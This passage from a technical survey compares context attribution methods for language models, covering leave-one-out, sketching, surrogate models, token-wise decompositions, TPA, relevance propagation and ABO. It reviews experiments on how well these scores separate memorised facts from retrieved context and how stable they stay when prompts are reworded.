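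AT2 scores are useful for ranking parts of the input, but they aren't contributions that add up to a total. Training optimizes a correlation, which stays the same if all the predictions double, so it doesn't determine the size of the scores. AT2 also needs the model's attention weights, which commercial interfaces don't provide.

### Sketching and the number of calls

None of these shortcuts has a guaranteed limit on its error for a real language model. Liaw and colleagues prove such a limit for leave-one-out scores, but only under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds as tokens fade out.

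They let attention masking be partial, so that a number z between 0 and 1 says how far a token is hidden. The response's log-probability is then a function of z, which we can write as a Taylor series:

score = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + c₃z³ + …

At z = 1 the token is gone, so the score without it is the sum of all the coefficients. One forward and one backward pass give c₀ and c₁ for every token. Using only these two coefficients takes little compute but can be very inaccurate. For example, if a token receives 60% of an attention head's weight, and the scores behind the attention weights stay fixed, its share falls by 60 percentage points as z goes from 0 to 1. The first-order term accounts for only 24 of those points, the second-order term for 14.4 and the third-order term for 8.6. If the token starts with a 10% share, the first-order term accounts for 9 of the 10 points.

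The full series has coefficients for every combination of tokens, so there are too many higher terms to calculate directly. Sketching uses random mixtures of the coefficients to estimate the ones needed. At second order, the coefficients form a table A with a row and a column for each token, and only the diagonal entries matter for removing single tokens. The algorithm can calculate the product of A with any list of numbers g without writing out A. Suppose the first row of A is 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, and g consists of random signs. For g = (+1, −1, +1), the first entry of the product is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. For g = (+1, +1, −1), it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The average is the diagonal entry, 0.5, because the other entries cancel. In general, each result must be multiplied by the token's own sign in g before averaging. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which makes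 the same idea work for the higher terms.

One such mixture estimates every token's contribution. Tokens that interact strongly with others get noisy estimates, so the algorithm identifies the tokens with the noisiest estimates and runs the model with each of them removed.

The guarantee rests on stability. Take the coefficients of degree r for all combinations of tokens, square them, add them up and take the square root. The result must be no larger than α / 4^r, for some constant α. The combined size of the terms then shrinks quickly, and only a limited number of tokens can have noisy estimates, however long the prompt is. Let ε be the error allowed, as a fraction of α. With a fixed probability of success such as 99%, the number of calls is at most proportional to

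√log(1/ε) / ε

or to the number of tokens n, if that is smaller. A direct adaptation of an earlier sketching method would need about log(n) / ε² calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm with this kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which finding all the leave-one-out scores amounts to finding the diagonal of an unknown table from its products with chosen lists of numbers. An algorithm that exploited the model's internal structure in some other way could still be faster.

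The number of calls doesn't depend on input length because of the assumption. If α grows with the prompt, the permitted error grows too. With the settings in the proof, an error of α/16 and a 90% chance of success take about 12,800 calls, so the method would save calls only on prompts with more tokens than that. These settings were chosen for the proof, and practical use might need far fewer calls. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it calculates gradients and higher derivatives, which requires full access to the model.

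The way attention works gives a reason to doubt that the condition holds. In the example of a fading token, each term equals the previous one in size, multiplied by the token's share of the attention. Tokens that receive more than a quarter of a head's attention will therefore generally violate the condition, and they are likely to include decisive tokens.

Liaw and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiment. They gave Llama-3.2-1B one prompt with twelve short passages, and only the seventh contained the answer. The gradient alone ranked that passage first, so they measured its effect exactly and applied sketching to the other eleven. For these, the combined size of the coefficients fell over the four degrees they measured, as stability requires, and the new estimates varied less than those of the earlier method. They call the experiment "extremely minimal" and note that removing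 all twelve passages one by one may be faster.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response, and AT2 and sketching need the model's internals. Users of a closed model may have neither, but they could instead run one of these methods on an open model and apply the result to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested when this works, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

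Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each model they calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change. They measured agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula predicts from the other's:

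| Pairs of models | Agreement on answers: median (range) | Agreement on sentence scores: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Two open models | 0.65 (0.17–0.80) | 0.40 (0.09–0.56) |
| One open, one closed | 0.67 (0.10–0.85) | 0.40 (0.03–0.56) |
| All pairs | 0.72 (0.10–0.96) | 0.45 (0.03–0.83) |

Every pair of models agreed less on the sentence scores than on the answers. For a typical open and closed pair, the open model's scores predicted only 40% of the variation in the closed model's scores. The highest agreement, 0.83, was between two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, poorly predicted even the answers of larger models in its own family.

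Agreement on answers is also weaker evidence than it looks that two models rely on the same sentences. Chlenski and colleagues found that agreement between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all the questions, but 0.42 over those whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 over those whose correct answer was no. Much of the overall figure came from both models getting the same questions right, which they can do while relying on different sentences.

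An open model's attention patterns were even less useful for predicting a closed model's sentence scores. Averaged attention predicted almost none of the variation in those scores (median r² of 0.001), even though it was very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.90). Attention patterns can therefore be common to many models and still reveal little about which parts of the input any of them relies on. AT2 avoids part of this problem by choosing among attention heads, but it learns its coefficients for one model.

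These results are less encouraging than AttriBoT's correlation of 0.94 between two Llama models, which corresponds to an r² of 0.88. The task may explain much of the difference. In HotpotQA, removing the sentence that contains the answer makes a specific response much less probable for almost any model. In a yes-or-no question, a sentence may change the probabilities of the two answers only slightly, and its effect can differ between models.

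The closed models in this test, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provide the probabilities of their most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, which provide none, so whether explanations transfer to such models remains untested. A user can still choose which sources to check with an open model, then remove them from the closed model's prompt and see whether its answers change. This takes only a few calls per source if the effect is large.

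## Splits computed from the model's internal steps

If we can access a model's internals, we can run it once on the original input and follow each token's influence through the calculation. This assigns a contribution to every token without removing any text.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. At first, the vector represents only the token at that position. Each layer then updates the vector in two steps.

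In the attention step, each attention head takes a weighted sum of information from this position and earlier ones, and the layer adds the results to the vector. In the feed-forward step, the layer processes each position separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a nonlinear function called the activation function. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the position's vector. Before each step, the model normalizes the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalized vector at the last position by a matrix to get the logits.

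Most of these operations can be applied to each term of a sum separately. If a vector is a + b, multiplying it by a matrix W gives Wa + Wb. The exceptions are the attention weights, the divisor used in normalization and the activation function. Each depends on a and b together, so we can't calculate its effect on a without knowing b.

### Holding the nonlinear steps fixed

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid this problem by recording what the nonlinear steps did in one run and then treating those values as constants. They keep a separate share of every vector for each input token. At the start, the vector at position 5 belongs entirely to token 5. If an attention head then gives position 2 a weight of 0.3, it passes on 0.3 times each share stored at position 2. Normalization divides every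 share by the same recorded number. For the activation function, they use the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at the recorded value. At the end,

logit of a candidate = bias term + sum of the input tokens' shares

The bias term collects the intercepts of the tangents and constants that the model learned in training. It isn't the model's score for an empty input, so this additive split has a different baseline from one based on ablation.

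Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, checked a similar sum numerically on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. At 32-bit precision, the error was about a millionth of the variation in the output vector. But the sum holds only for the input that produced the recorded values. Even a slightly different input changes the attention weights and the other constants, so the shares don't reliably predict the effect of editing the prompt.

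### One neuron and three exact splits

Different ways of holding a step fixed can give the same total but different contributions. Take a neuron with the activation function x × sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose token A adds 4 to the neuron's input and token B subtracts 2, so the input is 2 and the output is 1.76.

| Rule | A | B | Bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, as in Oh and Schuler | 4.36 | −2.18 | −0.42 | 1.76 |
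| Fixed value of sigmoid(x), as in Golden | 3.52 | −1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Softmax of the tokens' inputs | 1.76 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.76 |

The softmax rule comes from *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which divides each neuron's output among the tokens in proportion to the exponential of what each token added to the neuron's input, here e⁴ for A and e⁻² for B. These proportions are always positive, so B gets a tiny positive share even though it lowered the neuron's input. Removing B's input would raise the output from 1.76 to 3.93, so B's leave-one-out score is −2.17. Removing A's input instead would lower the output to −0.24, so A's score is 2.00. The tangent rule nearly matches the leave-one-out score for B but gives A more than twice its leave-one-out score.

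Methods also differ in how much of the output they credit to the bias term. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies models with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the input tokens add 3 to a neuron's input and a learned bias subtracts 1, so the output is 2. A simple split credits the tokens with 3 and the bias with −1. Without the tokens, however, the neuron's input would be −1 and its output would be 0, so the bias has an effect only because the tokens activated the neuron. The paper's improved method credits the bias with 0, the output it would produce on its own, and divides the 2 among the tokens.

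### Why probabilities do not split in the same way

Every input token affects the sum over the vocabulary by which softmax divides, so the shares of a logit don't become shares of a probability. The sum cancels when we compare two candidates, a and b:

log [ p(a) / p(b) ] = logit of a − logit of b

Both logits are sums over the input tokens, so their difference is too. Suppose the input mentions "the day after the Monday briefing" and the candidates for the output are "Tuesday" and "Monday". To keep the example small, we consider only the input tokens "after" and "Monday" and set the bias terms to zero.

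| Input token | Share of the logit of "Tuesday" | Share of the logit of "Monday" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "after" | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Monday" | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The log ratio is 1.4, so "Tuesday" is e^1.4 ≈ 4.1 times as probable as "Monday". If these are the only two candidates, "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.80. The input token "Monday" has the larger share of the logit of "Tuesday", but it makes "Tuesday" less probable because it raises the logit of "Monday" even more. Adding 10 to every logit would also leave the probabilities unchanged. A share of one logit is therefore hard to interpret without a competing candidate for comparison.

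If we subtract the shares of "after" from both logits, the probability of "Tuesday" falls from 0.80 to 0.35. If we subtract the shares of "Monday" instead, it rises to 0.88. The two effects are 0.45 and −0.08, which add up to 0.37. But if we subtract both tokens' shares, both candidates have a probability of 0.50, so the tokens' combined effect is 0.30.

The log ratio remains additive with a full vocabulary, but it explains only why the model gave "Tuesday" a higher probability than one named alternative. The log-odds of "Tuesday" against all other tokens combined again involve a sum of exponentials.

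Oh and Schuler accept the loss of additivity. They subtract one token's shares from all the logits, apply softmax, and record the fall in the log-probability of the next token. This differs from deleting the token and rerunning the model, because the attention weights don't change. In the OPT model with 125 million parameters, their scores correlated only weakly with attention weights. The correlation was highest in the first layer and tended to be lower in later layers, where each position's vector already mixes information from many tokens. Correlations with gradients were somewhat higher but still weak. Gradients approach zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token, even if that certainty comes entirely from the input.

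### Deletion tests of the token shares

Yang and colleagues tested their shares on RoBERTa, a text classifier that is now old. They deleted the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the original label fell, in percentage points:

| Method | Short film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| Shares with a separate bias term | 48.9 | 81.6 |
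| Shares with the bias redistributed | 57.7 | 87.1 |

Leave-one-out scores did much worse on the full reviews, where deleting one word among hundreds has little effect. On machine translation, where the test deleted only four tokens, they did slightly better, with 68.8 against 68.0 for the higher-scoring version of the shares. The shares took 1.3 seconds per translation to compute, and the leave-one-out scores took 21. Yang and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's activation function with ReLU when they trained it for the task, so the results apply to a modified model.

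They also examined whether it is reasonable to ignore the input's influence on attention weights and normalization. For the short reviews, the gradient through these steps averaged 0.0006 in size, compared with 10.35 through the rest of the model. In translation, the figures were 2.26 and 15.05, so the ignored part was much larger than for the reviews. Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, but removing a whole token can change attention much more.

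Hong and colleagues tested their version on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Masking the tokens it scored highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking the tokens that gradient or attention scores ranked highest. The methods did about equally well when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring tokens. The comparison did not include leave-one-out scores or other ablation methods.

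The same calculation can split internal quantities other than logits among the input tokens. Hong and colleagues gave models a question together with a false statement. They trained a simple classifier to recognize untruthful internal vectors, split its score among the input tokens, and masked the tokens that contributed most to an "untruthful" classification. Llama 3.1 8B completed factual statements correctly 60.6% of the time without the false information, 3.3% with it, and 59.2% after the masking. With an earlier method, which classifies each token by the vector at its own position, the model was correct 16.0% of the time. The earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models on another set of questions, TruthfulQA.

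### TPA and the change at each layer

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, split the probability itself. After every attention and feed-forward step, they convert the current vector at the last position into probabilities, as if the model ended there. The contribution of a step is the resulting change in the fragment's probability. For a model with two layers, the values for "Tuesday" might be:

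| Point in the calculation | Probability of "Tuesday" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vector | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| First attention step | 0.11 | +0.10 |
| First feed-forward step | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Second attention step | 0.56 | +0.50 |
| Second feed-forward step | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Final normalization | 0.80 | +0.14 |

The changes add up to exactly 0.80 because neighbouring terms cancel, as they do when we reveal sources one at a time. The total would therefore be right even if the intermediate probabilities were meaningless. They may be meaningless in early layers, because the model was trained to produce probabilities only from its final, normalized vector.

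To connect the changes to the input, Lu and colleagues divide each attention step's change among the heads, using the exponential of what each head adds to the fragment's logit. They then divide each head's share among the input tokens according to its attention weights. Adding up the results gives a total for each of seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, earlier output, the current token, the feed-forward steps, the initial vector and the final normalization.

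This division preserves the total but can assign credit to the wrong head. Suppose an attention step lowers the probability of "Tuesday" by 0.20, with one head adding 1 to its logit and another subtracting 3. TPA divides the change in proportion to e¹ and e⁻³, so the head that raised the logit gets 98% of the decrease (−0.196) and the head that lowered it gets −0.004. If the first head attended to the retrieved text, TPA would count that text as making "Tuesday" less probable.

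Lu and colleagues justify the split with a linear approximation in which each head's effect is proportional to what it adds to the logit. They switched to exponentials because dividing by the sum of the heads' logits is unstable when that sum is near zero. Exponentials fix the instability but lose the signs of the heads' contributions, which the approximation relies on.

The next division uses attention weights and ignores what each position supplied. Even the split between the model's knowledge and the documents is unclear, because the feed-forward steps process vectors that already contain information from the retrieved text. A large feed-forward contribution could come from the model's knowledge, from processing a document, or both.

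### Detecting hallucinations with TPA

Lu and colleagues use the seven numbers to detect hallucinations, which they define as statements inconsistent with the retrieved text. They average each source's contribution separately over nouns, verbs, numerals and other parts of speech, which gives 126 numbers per response. A classifier trained on labelled responses then predicts whether a response contains a hallucination.

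The table shows results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved text. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model that wrote the responses | AUC of TPA | Highest AUC of another method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.868 | 0.851 |
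| Llama 3 8B | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.910 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.824 | 0.792 |

TPA led for four of the five models, though Lu and colleagues compared it with only two other methods for Mistral and Qwen3. The labels for Qwen3 came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human labels on 82% of the responses in a separate check. On a second dataset with only 100 examples, TPA had the highest AUC for two of three models.

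These results show that the 126 numbers help detect hallucinations, but not that each number measures the influence of its named source. A classifier can learn from any consistent pattern, even one produced by dividing credit incorrectly. One of the most informative features for Llama 2 7B was the contribution of the final normalization to numerals. A high value suggested a hallucination for that model but a faithful answer for Llama 2 13B. The classifier can learn a separate rule for each model, but someone reading the number as an explanation would not know which of the two a high value suggests.

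### Relevance propagation compared with leave-one-out scores

Relevance propagation divides the model's output score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each step preserves the total, but the split can depend on how the software arranges the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and a rule that splits credit equally between two factors. If a program calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 either way, because replacing any of them with zero makes the product zero.

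You et al. then compared two versions of relevance propagation on BERT. AttnLRP passes credit back through the attention weights as well as through the information they combine. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed, as the token-share methods do. The first two columns of results show the correlation with leave-one-out scores. The last two show scores from a test that removes tokens one after another, where a higher score means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

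| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, full reviews | Removal test, short reviews | Removal test, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Treating attention as fixed brought the scores much closer to leave-one-out scores on short reviews, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the rule for passing credit through softmax is a major source of error. For example, when a head spreads its attention evenly, the rule may assign little influence to any one token, although removing a token could change the output substantially.

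But both versions did better than leave-one-out scores when the test removed many tokens, especially from full reviews. So a low correlation with leave-one-out scores doesn't show that a ranking is bad at finding a group of important words. The experiments used one small, old model and hid tokens with an attention mask, so the correlations may differ for current language models.

### Optimized attention biases

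Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a 2025 conference paper, change the attention weights to see which tokens matter. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), gives each input token one adjustable number, α, and adds it to the values from which every head calculates its attention weights. A positive α draws more attention to the token. The method then searches for the values that minimise

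−log p(output token) + λ × sum of sigmoid(α) over all input tokens

The first term rewards making the original output more probable, and the second penalises extra attention. The final biases are the tokens' scores.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues hid a made-up fact, the password for "the zone of Hagazin", in irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They checked that the answer was correct, then measured the share of the total score that went to the system prompt, the hidden fact and the question. This table compares ABO with AT2, the method that learns which attention heads to trust:

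| Model and input length | Equal score for every token | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.5% | 21.2% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | 1.9% | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B, 1,000 tokens | 8.2% | 21.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B, 10,000 tokens | 0.8% | 5.0% | 15.4% |

In every test, ABO gave relevant text a larger share of its total score than the other methods did, although about 85% still went to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. This measure exaggerates the decline on long inputs because thousands of very small scores can add up to a large total. Zhang and colleagues describe the other methods' decline as a collapse. For the DeepSeek model, relevant tokens' share of the total ABO score fell between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, but the average relevant token's score rose from 7 to 22 times that of the average irrelevant token.

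In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring 95% of tokens before asking Qwen3 14B a question. The model answered 51.2% of the questions correctly with ABO's scores and 36.2% with AT2's. When they deleted only half the tokens, the results were nearly equal, at 81.7% with ABO and 81.2% with AT2.

ABO's scores measure how much extra attention to a token would help produce the output, which can differ from how much the token helped in the original run. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 50 mathematics problems that a model had answered incorrectly because it overlooked a word such as "remaining". Increasing attention to words they chose by hand corrected 45 of the answers. Those words apparently contributed little to the original answers, though they could have had a large effect with more attention. ABO's scores are also not an additive split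 of the probability, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can vary between runs.

### When internal scores and ablation disagree

A token's share can be large even when its leave-one-out score is zero. If the input contains two copies of the secretary's message and the attention heads attend to both, each copy supplies part of the final vector and gets a share. Deleting just one copy may still leave the probability unchanged.

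The opposite can happen when a word affects the model's attention. In the question "On which day does the committee meet?", the word "day" may direct attention to the names of weekdays. With attention held fixed, "Tuesday" in the source gets credit for the information it supplied, but "day" gets none for directing attention there. Deleting "day" might shift attention to the room number and change the answer. Huang and Chan's comparison of original and recalculated attention weights can test whether this is how "day" matters. If deleting "day" lowers the probability of "Tuesday" only when the model recalculates attention, then "day" mattered mainly by directing attention.

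An internal score can't establish that the answer would have been different without a document; that has to be tested by ablation, which means removing the document and running the model again. But a disagreement between the score and ablation can also come from the unnatural text that deletion leaves behind, so it helps to repeat the test with another way of removing the words. For long inputs, internal scores can identify a few candidate sections in one or two passes of the model, and ablation can then test those sections separately and together.

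## What the contributions show about context use

A low contribution from a retrieved passage can mean that the passage was irrelevant, or that the model could answer without it because it had learned the answer in training. Several studies from 2026 tested whether contributions can separate the use of memory from the use of context, or used interactions to examine how models process prompts.

### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

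To test the scores, Abbas and colleagues first had to determine whether each claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. They used their replacement test, in which they put a false value in the passages and ask the question again. They ran it on 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. They counted a claim as coming from the passages if the model switched to the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original one. They excluded values that also appeared in the question, and discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither value.

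For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967 after the researchers planted that year in the passages. But it dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 when the passages gave 1866, and it cited two of those passages.

The edit has to change every copy of the value. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still copy "2016" from the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". They wrongly counted such answers as memory. Correcting the titles and excluding values that appeared in the question lowered the share of claims counted as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

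The test also changes the situation it is meant to explain, because the original passages agreed with what the model knew and the edited ones contradict it. A model might rely on a passage that gives a plausible date but reject the same passage once the date is absurd. Abbas and colleagues therefore say that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the planted value but added the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. The researchers counted these claims as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. The rate therefore depends on the edit and on how the researchers class such answers.

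### How well each score detects memory

Abbas and colleagues then compared ten methods on the original answers. They measured detection by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests of TPA, on which guessing gives 0.5. Four of the ten methods show the pattern:

| Score | Range across six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Change in uncertainty at the disputed token when all passages are missing | 0.697–0.877 | 0.79 |
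| Change in the likelihood of the whole sentence when all passages are missing | 0.596–0.725 | 0.67 |
| Highest leave-one-out score of any passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
| Support for the claim, according to an entailment model | 0.452–0.553 | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to random ablations, scored 0.507 at detecting claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory, using 64 ablations per claim. Its 95% interval, 0.413 to 0.605, includes chance. Leave-one-out scores reached 0.541 on the same claims. Only 35 of these claims came from memory, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to detect them.

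None of these methods was designed to find the origin of a claim. Leave-one-out scores can be right about the effect of removing a passage and still do badly here. An invented example shows why. Two passages state the year of an event, and the table gives the probability of that year:

| Situation | No passages | One passage | Both passages | Answer after both passages change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
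| The model doesn't know the year | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The false year |
| The model knows the year but defers to the passages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The false year |
| The model knows the year and trusts its memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The original year |

Both passages have a leave-one-out score of zero in every row. In the first row, each passage makes up for the loss of the other, while in the other two rows the model's memory makes up for the loss of both. Removing both passages distinguishes the first row from the others, but no removal can distinguish the second row from the third, because the models in those rows behave differently only when the passages contradict their memory. Abbas and colleagues similarly explain that deleting a passage removes its support for every candidate answer and never makes the model choose between two of them.

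### What the token-level contrast measures

The best-performing score compares the entropy of the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the passages. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. If a model that has read only the question considers 16 years equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits, and a passage that names the year might reduce it almost to zero. If the model already gives one year a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is only 0.2 bits, so the passage can hardly reduce it. A small change in entropy therefore suggests that the model relied on memory.

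Looking at one token helps because only one or a few of the dozen or so tokens in a sentence contain the disputed value, and the rest add variation unrelated to where the fact came from. This may also partly explain the weak result for leave-one-out scores, if those scores cover the whole claim.

A simpler version of the contrast uses the change in the token's log-probability, v(all) − v(none), and had an AUROC of 0.695 to 0.855. So the total effect of the context, which an additive split divides among the passages, was a better guide to memory than the effects of single passages, though it doesn't show which passage mattered.

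The contrast also does not show what the model used. In the five larger models, entropy measured without the passages detected memory about as well as the change in entropy did, with differences below 0.02. Most of the information therefore comes from the model's predictions without the passages. With the passages present, entropy and log-probability at the disputed token were no better than chance in those models.

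Abbas and colleagues checked this by splitting Qwen2.5-7B's claims into 220 whose values the model could produce without the passages and 205 whose values it couldn't. In the first group, 13.2% of the claims came from memory, and in the second, 2.9%. The model still followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 values it knew. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC of the contrast fell to 0.651.

This is too weak for automatic warnings. A working detector also has to find the doubtful number in an answer, and scanning all the numbers lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even when the researchers supplied the number's position, at most 45% of the claims the detector flagged came from memory. The results cover numerical facts and models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they may not hold for other kinds of claims or for frontier models.

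### Teaching a model what its context contains

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* controls what a model knows by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen texts). The experiment uses 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six relevant segments of text, three from the collection used for fine-tuning and three from a collection the researchers withheld. The researchers compared three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Each time, they ranked the segments with four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

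The rankings changed considerably. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. Two random orders of six segments would average about 0.3, so the lowest values are hardly better than chance. Fine-tuning may have changed which segments mattered. Or the segments' scores may have been close together, since all six were chosen for their relevance to the question, and small disturbances could have reordered them. Fine-tuning the same models on unrelated text would help separate these explanations.

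Scores from the three methods based on the response's probability shifted lower after fine-tuning. TokenShapley scores, which the researchers computed from the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly. The researchers regard unstable scores as a fault, because a segment that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. Stability is a reasonable requirement for a measure of support, but a leave-one-out score should fall when the model learns the fact, because removing the segment then has less effect.

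The paper also tested whether the scores could identify which segments came from the fine-tuning collection. It used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model got wrong. Rules based on the scores labelled each segment as known from training or new in the context. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This failure may occur because a model that has learned the answer can produce it without any of the six segments, including the three that are new to it. All six can then have equally low scores, whichever collection they came from. The labels also describe where a segment came from, not whether the model used it for this answer. The result shows that removal scores are a poor way to identify where a segment came from, but it doesn't show that they measure the effect of removal incorrectly.

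The experiment also shows how much the segments overlapped. For the original Qwen3-32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context on its own, but removing it from the full context lost only 7% of that gain. The other segments could nearly replace it. These percentages depend on the choice of six relevant segments and on the multiple-choice format, in which a model can sometimes reach the correct option by ruling out the others.

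### Interactions under trivial rewording

Contributions can also change when the relevant text stays the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tested 50 open models on two multiple-choice question sets, ARC and MMLU. Five versions of the prompt contained the same question and options but differed in details such as "Answer" or "ANSWER", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". For each version, the study calculated the interactions among the words of the question and options, using the log-odds of the correct letter as the score.

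They counted an interaction as strong if its size was more than about a tenth of the largest, and as stable if it kept its sign between the two prompts and its size neither more than doubled nor fell by more than half. Even when the model chose the same answer, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in their case studies were unstable, as were most across the full data. When the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable, and about half reversed their sign, as we would expect if the signs under the two prompts were unrelated.

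A model's score can change while its answer stays the same. If the probability of "B" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still chooses "B", but the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.41. The baseline or the interactions must change to account for this drop. Some of the hidden instability is therefore a change in confidence that comparing answers would not reveal.

### Four factors that make interactions more stable

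The paper gives each model a score from 0 to 2, where lower means more stable. For every strong interaction, it divides the size of the change between two prompts by the interaction's average size under those prompts, then averages the results. Any reversal of sign counts as 2, even from 0.20 to −0.01, so the measure can make a small change look extreme. Scores on ARC ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for the base version of Mistral-7B.

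Four factors went with greater stability. The table gives examples for three of them:

| Factor | Less stable model | More stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Llama 3 8B, base version: 1.655 | Llama 3 8B, instruct version: 1.473 |
| Size | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters: 1.684 | Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters: 1.268 |
| Dense design | Qwen3 mixture of experts, 3 billion active parameters: 1.580 | Qwen3 dense model, 4 billion parameters: 1.483 |

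A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model selects a few of its subnetworks for each token. The paper suggests that a small change in the prompt can send the text to different subnetworks. In each of four pairs of models with similar numbers of active parameters, the dense model was more stable. The base version of Mixtral, a mixture of experts, was more stable than the base version of the dense Mistral-7B, but it used almost twice as many parameters per token.

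The fourth factor is worked examples in the prompt. For most models, the first example brought the largest improvement, and a second or third added less.

All four factors mainly stabilised small groups of words, which were already the most stable. These groups contained up to a third of the input parts, or up to four words in a 13-word question. Large groups remained unstable whatever the model's size or training.

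### How much of the instability comes from the method

The interaction formula could explain part of the contrast between small and large groups, because it amplifies noise more in larger groups. If a new prompt changes each score by an independent random amount of about 0.01, an interaction among four words changes by about 0.04 and one among twelve by about 0.64. Large groups would then look less stable even if the model handled every version of the input equally well. Their scores on the stability measure might also be so close to the maximum that a real improvement would barely show.

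The fitting procedure could also cause changes. It searches for a sparse combination of AND and OR interactions separately for each prompt, so two nearly identical sets of scores might produce different combinations.

Comparisons across model families also involve different ways of hiding words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses an "unknown" token for some models and a padding or end-of-text token for others. For two sizes of Qwen3, it uses padding intended for image input. All seven Qwen2.5 models get the same token, so a change of token can't explain why the larger ones were more stable, though larger models may be less affected by a strange token.

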